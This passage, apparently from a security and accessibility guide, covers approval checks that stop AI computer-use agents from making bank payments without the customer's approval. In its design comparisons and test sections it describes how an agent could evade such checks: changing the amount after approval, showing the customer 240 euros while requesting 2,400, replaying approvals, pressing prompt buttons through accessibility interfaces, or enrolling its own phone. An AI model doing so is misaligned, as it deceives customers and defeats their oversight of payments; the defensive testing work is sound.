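Countersign, a working example, uses the customer's phone as the trusted device. The phone creates a signing key in secure hardware, and the bank checks at enrolment that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. To approve a payment, the customer reads it in the app and gives a fingerprint or face scan. The phone then signs exactly the text it displayed. Countersign's core is about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each phone app, so adding something similar to an existing banking app looks practical.

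Countersign relies on the phone's operating system to display the right text. On Android, it blocks other apps from drawing over the approval screen and obtains a fresh report on the phone's integrity with every approval. But that report can't detect an attacker who took control after the phone last started. On an iPhone, the service can't check whether someone has removed Apple's software restrictions, and the app itself has to enforce the biometric check. Breckenridge and colleagues want phone makers to bring back a display like the one in Protected Confirmation.

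An agent on the same phone may be able to read Countersign's approval screen through an accessibility service, but it can't approve anything because it can't supply the fingerprint. Losing the phone is a harder problem because the prototype has no way to recover a key, and a bank that let customers enrol a new phone with an emailed code would reintroduce the weakness in Circle's wallets.

#### World's approval package

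World, a project that issues digital proof that someone is a unique human, offers a package for approving agents' actions. Each approval includes a proof from a verified person, but Breckenridge and colleagues found several reasons why this does not satisfy the requirement.

In the published version, the agent writes the description that the World app displays, and the proof doesn't cover that description. The agent could write "Pay 240 euros" while requesting 2,400. The package also doesn't check that the returned proof is for the requested action. An unreleased revision uses an ordinary World login, which doesn't show the person the action.

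The app's default confirmation is also weak, because it is a tap on the screen, which software can imitate. The app can ask for a live selfie, but the agent's computer controls whether it does, and the service can't verify afterwards that the check took place. Under a draft specification, secure hardware would sign a record of the check. Breckenridge and colleagues think that with this record and World's optional proof that the app is genuine, the app could reach strong I-HITL for actions the service has registered in advance.

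This assessment is based on documentation, developer tools and a simulator, because the app's code is not public. World mainly tries to establish that one real person is behind an account, and it permits that person to delegate to agents. Such proof may help limit each person to one free trial, but a bank can't use it to determine which payment the person approved.

### Agent Authenticator

I-HITL leaves the service to decide which actions need approval. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a way to set those limits in advance and give the agent its own identity. The paper describes a design, without a working implementation or measurements.

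A separate program, the Agent Authenticator, keeps one key per service in secure hardware and signs requests on behalf of the agent, which never holds a key itself. Before the agent can use a service, the human signs a *mandate* with a passkey. The mandate names the agent's key, the services and actions it covers, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Another agent can receive authority only if the mandate allows it, and never more than the first agent had.

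For each request, the Agent Authenticator signs a record called AgentData. It contains the service's address and challenge, the agent's credential, a hash of the mandate, a rating of how well the hardware protects the key, a counter and the action. Two flags replace WebAuthn's flags for presence and verification. One indicates that the action is within the mandate, and the other that a human approved this particular action. When the second flag is set, the request also includes a passkey signature over the hash of the record, so nobody can reuse the approval for another action.

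For the invoice, a mandate could allow payments of up to 250 euros to the plumber until Friday. The Agent Authenticator would refuse a payment of 2,400 euros without asking the customer, so the customer wouldn't have to notice the extra zero. If the mandate required approval for every payment, the signature would cover the amount, and the bank would reject any later change to it.

The design is less clear about what the approver sees. The approver's device receives a summary of the action, but an ordinary passkey signature doesn't prove that the device displayed it. In practice, the approver could trust a summary shown on a separate, uncompromised phone. But if they approve on the agent's own computer, an attacker who controls the screen could display a different amount. Ganesan's analysis excludes attackers with administrator rights on that computer.

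A computer-use agent could also bypass this arrangement. Ganesan designed it mainly for agents that write software and send requests to online services, where each request can carry an AgentData record. An agent that presses "Send" in the bank's ordinary application sends no such record. Unless the bank also requires approval for sensitive payments made there, the agent could make them through the customer's logged-in session.

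### The invoice, from request to payment

Suppose the agent has filled in the form for the 240-euro invoice, and the bank requires approval on the customer's phone. When the agent presses "Send", the bank does not pay. Its server stores the payment and sends the phone a record like this:

```
action        payment
from          account ending 3106
payee         Hartmann Plumbing, account ending 8842
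amount        240.00 EUR
reference     invoice 1187
payment no.   70415
nonce         random value chosen by the bank
expires       10:14:00
```

The phone displays the action, both accounts, the payee, the amount and the reference. The customer compares them with the invoice and gives a fingerprint, and the phone signs the complete record. The bank checks that the signature comes from the key enrolled for this customer, that the record has not expired and that nobody has used the nonce before. It then compares the signed record with the payment it is about to make.

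Suppose the amount in the form changes to 2,400 euros after the customer has approved 240.00. The signature covers only the original amount, so the bank refuses the new payment. It would be safer still for the bank to pay from the stored record and ignore later changes to the form. If the agent submits the original approval again, the bank recognises the nonce and refuses that too.

The harder case is an agent that tells the customer the amount is 240 while asking the bank to approve 2,400. The table gives the outcome each design implies in both cases, assuming the bank performs every check the design provides.

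| Design | Amount changes after approval | Agent claims 240 but requests 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| "Confirm" button or emailed code | Accepts | Accepts |
| Not-a-Bot | Accepts if somebody is typing or clicking | Accepts if somebody is typing or clicking |
| Gyrus | Rejects | Customer sees 2,400 |
| WebAuthn with a random challenge | Accepts | Accepts |
| WebAuthn with payment details in the challenge, no trusted display | Rejects | Accepts |
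| Android presence-bound key that signs the payment details | Rejects | Accepts if the agent controls the screen |
| Protected Confirmation | Rejects | Customer sees 2,400 |
| Countersign | Rejects | Customer sees 2,400 |
| World's published package | Accepts | Accepts |
| Agent Authenticator, as designed | Rejects | Depends on the approver's device |

A customer who is shown 2,400 may approve it without reading, and the bank then receives a valid signature for the wrong amount. The same happens if the form already showed 2,400 before the customer approved, as in the agent's original mistake.

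### Forty prompts or one

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. Suppose the agent needs 40 steps to pay the invoice, including opening the application, finding the payee and filling in each field. If the customer must approve every step and each approval takes five seconds, the prompts take 200 seconds, perhaps longer than making the payment by hand. Almost all the prompts concern steps that are easy to undo. By the time a prompt with the wrong amount appears, the customer is in the habit of approving without reading.

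A single prompt at payment takes five seconds and is more likely to get the customer's attention than one of 40 prompts. Suppose customers read 20% of prompts when there are 40, and 90% when there is only one. Out of 1,000 payments with a wrong amount, 800 would get through with 40 prompts and 100 with one, even though the 40 prompts would look more careful in a log.

It is unknown how often people read the prompts in these designs. Ganesan writes that user studies are needed to find out whether people review such prompts carefully. Breckenridge and colleagues leave the question outside their model and accept that their proof is evidence that a person approved the action, but not that the person paid attention.

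One approval prompt is not enough if an earlier step is also hard to undo. The bank should ask for separate approval when the agent adds a new payee, raises a spending limit or changes the phone that receives approvals. It should also apply the approval limit to the combined total of payments, since an agent could otherwise split 2,400 euros into ten payments, each below the limit. For routine steps, a mandate with a low limit protects the customer without interrupting them.

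If the woman who operates her computer with one switch needs 15 seconds to reach and answer each prompt, 40 prompts take her ten minutes.

A malicious program may deliberately tire the customer with repeated requests until they give in. Attackers already do this with login-approval apps. The bank can limit this by allowing only one open request at a time and, if the customer refuses, stopping the task until the customer restarts it.

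## Testing the checks, including with people who use assistive technology

A check can fail by letting an agent send money that nobody approved, or by blocking a customer who uses a screen reader or a switch to pay an invoice. A bank that tests only with agents and its own staff will probably miss the second kind of failure.

### The test matrix

The matrix pairs each of six sources of action with two actions in the bank's application. Typing the payee's name is an ordinary action because the customer can correct it before any money leaves the account, while sending the 240 euros is a sensitive action.

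| Source | Type the payee's name | Send 240 euros |
|---|---|---|
| A person's hand | Accept | Hold the payment until the person approves it on their phone |
| Screen reader | Accept | Hold it; the person can hear the payee and amount, then approve |
| Switch control | Accept, however slowly the letters arrive | Hold it; the person can answer with their switch before the request expires |
| Voice control | Accept | Hold it; the person can approve, but a recording of their voice can't |
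| Authorised agent | Accept within the agent's limits and log its name | Hold it; the agent can't answer the prompt |
| External input device | Accept and log a device, not a person | Hold it; the device can't answer the prompt |

The bank holds the payment for approval in every row, including the first, because if a press from a physical keyboard skipped the approval, an agent plugged in as a keyboard would skip it too. The rows differ in who must be able to answer the prompt and who must be prevented from answering it. Some disabled customers use an external device as their everyday keyboard, so the last row needs a second trial in which such a customer approves the payment.

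### Running the tests

1. Set up test accounts, a computer for each operating system the bank supports, and a separate phone for approvals. Record the version of every program involved and the permissions it holds, because the results apply only to that combination.

2. Run each cell by every route the source can use. On Windows, an agent needs separate trials for `Invoke`, for `SendInput` with and without UIAccess, for messages to a single window, and for browser commands.

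3. Run each sensitive cell four times. The person approves, refuses, doesn't answer, or approves after a script has changed the amount in the form to 2,400 euros. In the last trial, the bank may pay the amount that the person saw and approved, or nothing.

4. Take the result from the bank's payment records. The screen and the agent's own report can both be wrong.

5. Use a script for attempts to get past the check, and a real model to find out whether an authorised agent can still do its work. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that agents often completed every step of a task except the last, such as clicking "Save". If an agent stopped before pressing "Send", a tester might wrongly credit the check.

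6. Ask people who use assistive technology to complete both columns on their own devices, with their own settings.

7. Repeat the tests after any major update to the operating system, the bank's application or the agent.

### Four failures to provoke

The bank's developers may have put the check only in the code that handles clicks. To find out, the tester runs a script that calls `Invoke` on "Send" without moving the mouse or pressing a key. The tester also tries the Enter key, any keyboard shortcut, and older screens that can still make a payment. If any of these sends money without a prompt, the developers should move the check to the bank's server, which every payment must pass through.

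Another common weakness is a prompt that the agent can operate. To test for this, the script tries to press the prompt's buttons through the accessibility interface, click their positions on the screen, and type through an external device while the prompt is open. It also searches notifications, email and the clipboard for codes. Even if all these attempts fail, an agent may be able to enrol its own phone through the account recovery pages, so the tester should try those too.

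Old permissions can survive in places the settings page doesn't show. The tester grants a program control, revokes it, and has the program try a harmless button press, first while still running and then after a restart. A second trial should cover an operating-system upgrade, since macOS 27.3 keeps permissions users granted earlier. The bank also has old permissions to test, such as an expired mandate or a phone the customer has replaced.

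To test whether an approval works for another action, the tester saves a genuine approval for 240 euros and submits it again. In separate attempts, the tester changes the amount, changes the payee, or waits until the approval has expired. The tester should also send two copies at the same moment, because a server that checks the nonce before marking it as used may accept both. Finally, the tester submits the approval through the bank's API, where different code may check it. Approval binding should block all of these attempts.

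### Counting the errors

A false acceptance occurs when the bank carries out a sensitive action without a valid approval. A false rejection occurs when the check stops an action that an authorised person wanted and tried to complete. The two rates have different denominators:

*false acceptance rate* = unapproved attempts that succeed / all unapproved attempts

*false rejection rate* = genuine attempts that fail / all genuine attempts

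Testers should count a genuine attempt as failed if the person runs out of time, gives up, or needs somebody else to press the button. If they count only refusals by the server, they will miss a blind customer whose screen reader never announced the prompt.

A check can have a high overall pass rate even if an entire group can't pass it. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (Bleeker and Gotsch, 2025) describes a test that shows a moving number with the same random black-and-white texture as its background. People can see the number because it moves differently from the background, while a single frame contains no useful signal. In an online survey, 181 of 182 participants solved the task, in 10.7 seconds on average. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not solve it, although newer models might. Blind customers couldn't pass this check because they can't see the number,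 even though it rejected only about 0.5 per cent of survey participants.

Suppose a bank tests a check with 1,000 customers, 20 of whom use screen readers. The check stops 15 of the 20 and 5 of the other 980. The false rejection rate is 2 per cent overall, but 75 per cent for screen-reader users and about 0.5 per cent for everyone else. The bank should report the rate separately for screen readers, switch control and voice control, because a check that works with one may fail with another.

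To do this, the bank needs to know which participants use assistive technology. W3C's draft *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021) discusses proposals for a register of disabled users. Disabled people and their organisations usually oppose such registers strongly because of privacy and stigma. The bank can instead recruit volunteers who choose to share this information, and leave its other customers' disabilities out of the analysis.

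### What a small sample can show

Finding no failures doesn't establish that the failure rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
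|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than 30 trials, 3/*n* is a good shortcut for the exact one-sided limit used in the table. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) demonstrate the approximation in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication.

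If all 20 screen-reader users in a test complete a payment, the check could still stop up to about one in seven such customers. If one of the 20 fails, that upper bound rises to about 22 per cent. To show that the rate is below 5 per cent, a bank needs 59 participants without a failure, and it may be hard to find that many people who use less common equipment. The bank can still learn a lot from a few participants, because even one person who can't reach the "Approve" button has found a fault that the developers can fix.

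Asking 20 people to make 15 payments each produces 300 attempts, but doesn't justify the 1 per cent bound for customers in general. A person who can use the prompt once can probably use it again, so the attempts are not independent. Tuyl and colleagues also warn against treating three as a reasonable limit on the number of future failures. If the true rate were 1 per cent, another 300 independent attempts would produce four or more failures about 35 per cent of the time.

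For false acceptances, the bound covers only attempts like the ones in the test. Three hundred failed `Invoke` calls provide no evidence about browser commands, and an attacker who finds one working route can use it every time, so testers should cover every route before repeating any one hundreds of times. Repetition is most useful for faults that depend on timing, such as the server accepting two copies of an approval.

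### What A11y-CUA shows about differences in interaction

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' A11y-CUA dataset helps explain why tests with sighted mouse users are not enough. It contains 40.4 hours of recordings and 158,325 events from 16 people aged 20 to 60. Eight of them were blind or low-vision and had used screen readers for an average of 14 years.

The 60 tasks, all on Windows, fell into five categories of 12: web browsing, media, document editing, system operations, and workflows that usually involved several applications. They included adding a frying pan to a shopping basket and making a chart in Excel. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 under default conditions, with only the keyboard, and with the screen magnified to 150 per cent.

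| | Tasks completed (%) | Mean time per task (seconds) | Mouse actions per task | Keyboard actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted participants | 99.2 | 92 | 52 | 21 |
| Blind or low-vision participants | 84.6 | 211 | 0 | 179 |
| Claude, default | 78.3 | 325 | 38 | 67 |
| Claude, keyboard only | 41.7 | 651 | None allowed | 211 |
| Claude, magnified screen | 28.3 | 1,072 | 65 | 242 |

A second model, Qwen3-VL, completed 20 per cent of the tasks in its default mode and none in the other two. Both models date from 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform. The recordings of people are more useful for designing a check.

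Tab and arrow key presses made up about 72 per cent of blind and low-vision participants' keyboard actions, mostly to move through the screen. Participants often waited for the screen reader to finish speaking before continuing. Their success rate was 93.8 per cent for system operations but 65.6 per cent for workflows, in which they often lost their place when switching applications. The researchers ended a task after roughly eight minutes, so some participants may have failed because they ran out of time.

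All eight also failed a task that required selecting part of the screen to record, because they didn't know the complicated keyboard shortcuts for it. All eight sighted participants completed it by dragging the mouse. A "slide to approve" control could cause the same difficulty unless it has a simple keyboard equivalent.

Blind and low-vision participants sometimes repeated an action to confirm that it had worked. A bank customer who does this might press "Send" twice. The bank should make only one payment, show only one prompt, and not treat the second press as an attack. Testers can easily add this case to the matrix.

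People within each group also worked differently from one another. In one web task, one blind or low-vision participant searched the page with shortcuts and averaged 3.7 seconds per action, while another moved through it in small steps and averaged about one second. Claude averaged about three seconds per action across all tasks in its default mode. A check that flagged Claude's average pace as too slow for a human would also have flagged the first participant on that task.

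The dataset is a limited model for testing because all the participants used Windows, none of the blind and low-vision participants is listed as using switch or voice control, and the tasks did not test payment approvals. Two of the eight blind or low-vision participants tried personal shortcuts that did not work on the team's laptops, which is a good reason to run approval tests on people's own devices.

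### How a check excludes people

The most obvious barrier is a prompt that the screen reader can't read. The developer may have drawn the amount as a picture without a text label, or the prompt may open on a desktop where the customer's screen reader isn't running. The tester should turn off the display and try to learn the payee and amount from speech alone. If the customer hears only "Approve, button", their approval is poor evidence that they knew what they were approving.

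Other customers can read the prompt but can't make the gesture. Some people have no fingers, and a sensor may no longer read an older person's fingerprints reliably. W3C notes that relying on a single biometric does not satisfy EU public procurement rules or US Section 508 rules. It recommends offering a choice of unrelated biometrics, such as a fingerprint or a face scan.

A time limit can exclude someone who could otherwise complete the check. Suppose a sighted customer needs 60 seconds to read and approve a payment, and the request expires after 90. If a blind customer takes 2.3 times as long, as participants in A11y-CUA did on average, they need about 138 seconds. The bank should base the limit on the slowest participants in its tests, since some people take much longer than the average.

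Assistive technology can make a person's input look automated. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), Cloudflare, which protects websites, combines several signals into a score for how likely a request is to be automated. A website visitor who never moves the mouse may get a score that suggests automation.

W3C reported in 2021 that people who used only a keyboard with version 2 of Google's reCAPTCHA often received an inaccessible visual test instead of a checkbox. Some could not get the audio version either, only a message that their computer might be sending automated queries. Google's system may have changed since then, but a bank's own detector can also mistake keyboard-only users for bots.

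In A11y-CUA, all eight blind or low-vision participants and three of the sighted participants operated the researchers' laptops through remote-access software. A check that refused any input created by software would probably have refused all eleven.

### WCAG rules and alternatives that keep the security claim

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the main international standard for making websites accessible. W3C added nine requirements in version 2.2. Each requirement has a level, from A (the most basic) to AAA (the strictest).

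W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains the rule most relevant to authentication. No step of an authentication process may depend on a cognitive function test, such as remembering a password, solving a puzzle or copying out a code, unless the site meets one of four conditions. The site can offer another method without such a test, provide help such as support for a password manager, ask the person to recognise objects, or ask them to identify a picture or other non-text content that they supplied earlier. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.9 Accessible Authentication (Enhanced) (Level AAA)* describes a stricter version without the last two options.

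The rule covers people logging in to existing accounts, so it may not apply to every payment approval. A bank should still follow it for payments, because a customer who can't copy a code at login will have the same problem when approving a payment. NHS Digital's *3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum)* describes a short manual test. The tester looks for memory tests and puzzles, tries to paste a password or use another method, and checks that the page's scripts don't stop the browser from saving login details.

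If the customer copies a code to the computer's clipboard to paste it, an agent on that computer may read and submit it. The same problem arises when a trusted device displays a private code for the customer to type. Approving directly on the device avoids both copying the code and leaking it. W3C confirms that security keys, approval apps, and operating-system methods such as Windows Hello and Touch ID are not cognitive function tests.

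According to W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)*, a site with a time limit must let people turn it off, set it to at least ten times the default, or extend it with a simple action after a warning. People must have at least 20 seconds to respond to the warning. Section 508 Coordinators' *Adjustable Time Limits*, a test procedure for US government websites, requires that people can extend the limit at least ten times.

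The rule has exceptions, but a bank probably doesn't need one for its approvals. When a request expires, the server can cancel its nonce and let the customer ask for a new request for the same payment without filling in the form again. The 20-second minimum is too short for some people. The woman who needs 15 seconds to reach a prompt with her switch would have only five left to hear the warning and decide.

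Each alternative has to support the same security claim as the method it replaces:

| Barrier | Alternative | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can't use the fingerprint reader | A face scan, or a PIN entered on the phone | Whether another program on the phone can read or enter the PIN |
| The customer can't press the security key's contact | A key with a larger or better-placed button | Whether software can imitate the press |
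| The customer can't see the approval screen | Speech or a braille display on the approval phone | Whether the words come from the record that the phone signs |
| The customer can't answer in time | A new request for the same payment | Whether the old approval still works |
| The customer can't copy a code | Direct approval on the phone | Whether the signature covers the payee and the amount |

A separate phone lets customers use their own assistive technology without giving the agent on the laptop a way to approve payments. The bank doesn't need to block accessibility services on the phone if an approval also requires a fingerprint or face scan. The tester should still compare what the screen reader speaks with what the phone signs. If the text label contains 240 and the signed record contains 2,400, a blind customer will approve the wrong payment.

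Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *2FA* that passkeys suit disabled people because passkeys work with the accessibility features and settings of devices they already know. This is a good reason to start with passkeys, but it doesn't show that a particular payment prompt works. *Broken Access* (2026) uses a framework called AWARE to examine the security and accessibility of authentication with a screen reader, including passkeys and approval requests sent to a phone. A bank should also assess security and accessibility together, because a fix for one can damage the other.

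The bank should start planning for these customers before it chooses its hardware. According to *Guidance for Making FIDO Deployments Accessible to Users with Disabilities* (2022), from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, 15 per cent of the world's population has a disability. The bank should offer a choice of methods at enrolment and let customers register two, so that someone who loses the use of one hand can still approve payments. A telephone call to a member of staff can help some people, but a voice-only service excludes deaf customers.

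### A log that separates the agent from the person

After a test or a disputed payment, an investigator needs to know who requested the action and who approved it. A single entry reading "customer sent payment" hides the difference. For the invoice, the bank could keep three entries:

```
10:04:17
  requested by   InvoiceHelper 3.2, identified by the operating system
  route          accessibility interface, "press"
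  target         button "Send", payment 70415
  approval       none
  result         held, approval requested

10:05:40
  requested by   customer's enrolled phone
  route          signed approval
  target         payment 70415
  approval       A-2093, signature valid
  result         approval accepted

10:05:41
  requested by   bank's payment service
  route          internal
  target         payment 70415, 240.00 EUR to Hartmann Plumbing
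  approval       A-2093
  result         paid
```

The field for the requesting program must allow the value "unknown", which will be common on current systems. The software must never fill a gap with "customer". When the field contains a name, the entry should record whether the operating system or the agent supplied it.

The target should include an identifier as well as the button's name, because the name may not be unique. The approval reference should lead to the complete signed record, so that someone can recheck the signature and amount later. The result should come from the payment service, not from the return value of `Invoke`. The bank should also log refused and expired requests to help it find customers who can't get through the checks.

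The recorder that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues built is a good starting point for the target field. For each event, it saves the time, the process, the window, the focused element and the element under the pointer. But its listed fields don't include the source of the input, and the process it saves appears to be the application in use. A developer who mistook that process for the requester would record the bank's application as the source of every press.

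A detailed log, like a detailed input label, can reveal a customer's disability. In ordinary use, the bank should therefore record a press from a screen reader or a switch program only as "customer's input method". Participants can agree to a more detailed record during a test.

None of this establishes who pressed "Send" if an attacker controls the software that reports the source. Malware with that much control could attribute its own press to the keyboard or the agent, or leave the press out. A signature from the operating system would then show only that its key signed the label, which could still be false. Copying each entry immediately to a server that doesn't allow changes protects it from later editing, but doesn't correct an entry that was already false.

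The bank would still have its own payment record and the signed approval from the customer's phone. If the attacker controls only the laptop, that approval remains good evidence that someone approved 240 euros on the enrolled phone. It doesn't show which program requested the payment, and it is much weaker evidence if the attacker also controls the phone's display.

Testers can simulate a compromised laptop by replacing the reporting software with a version that labels every press as physical keyboard input. The log will then be wrong, but the bank should still hold the payment until the customer approves it.
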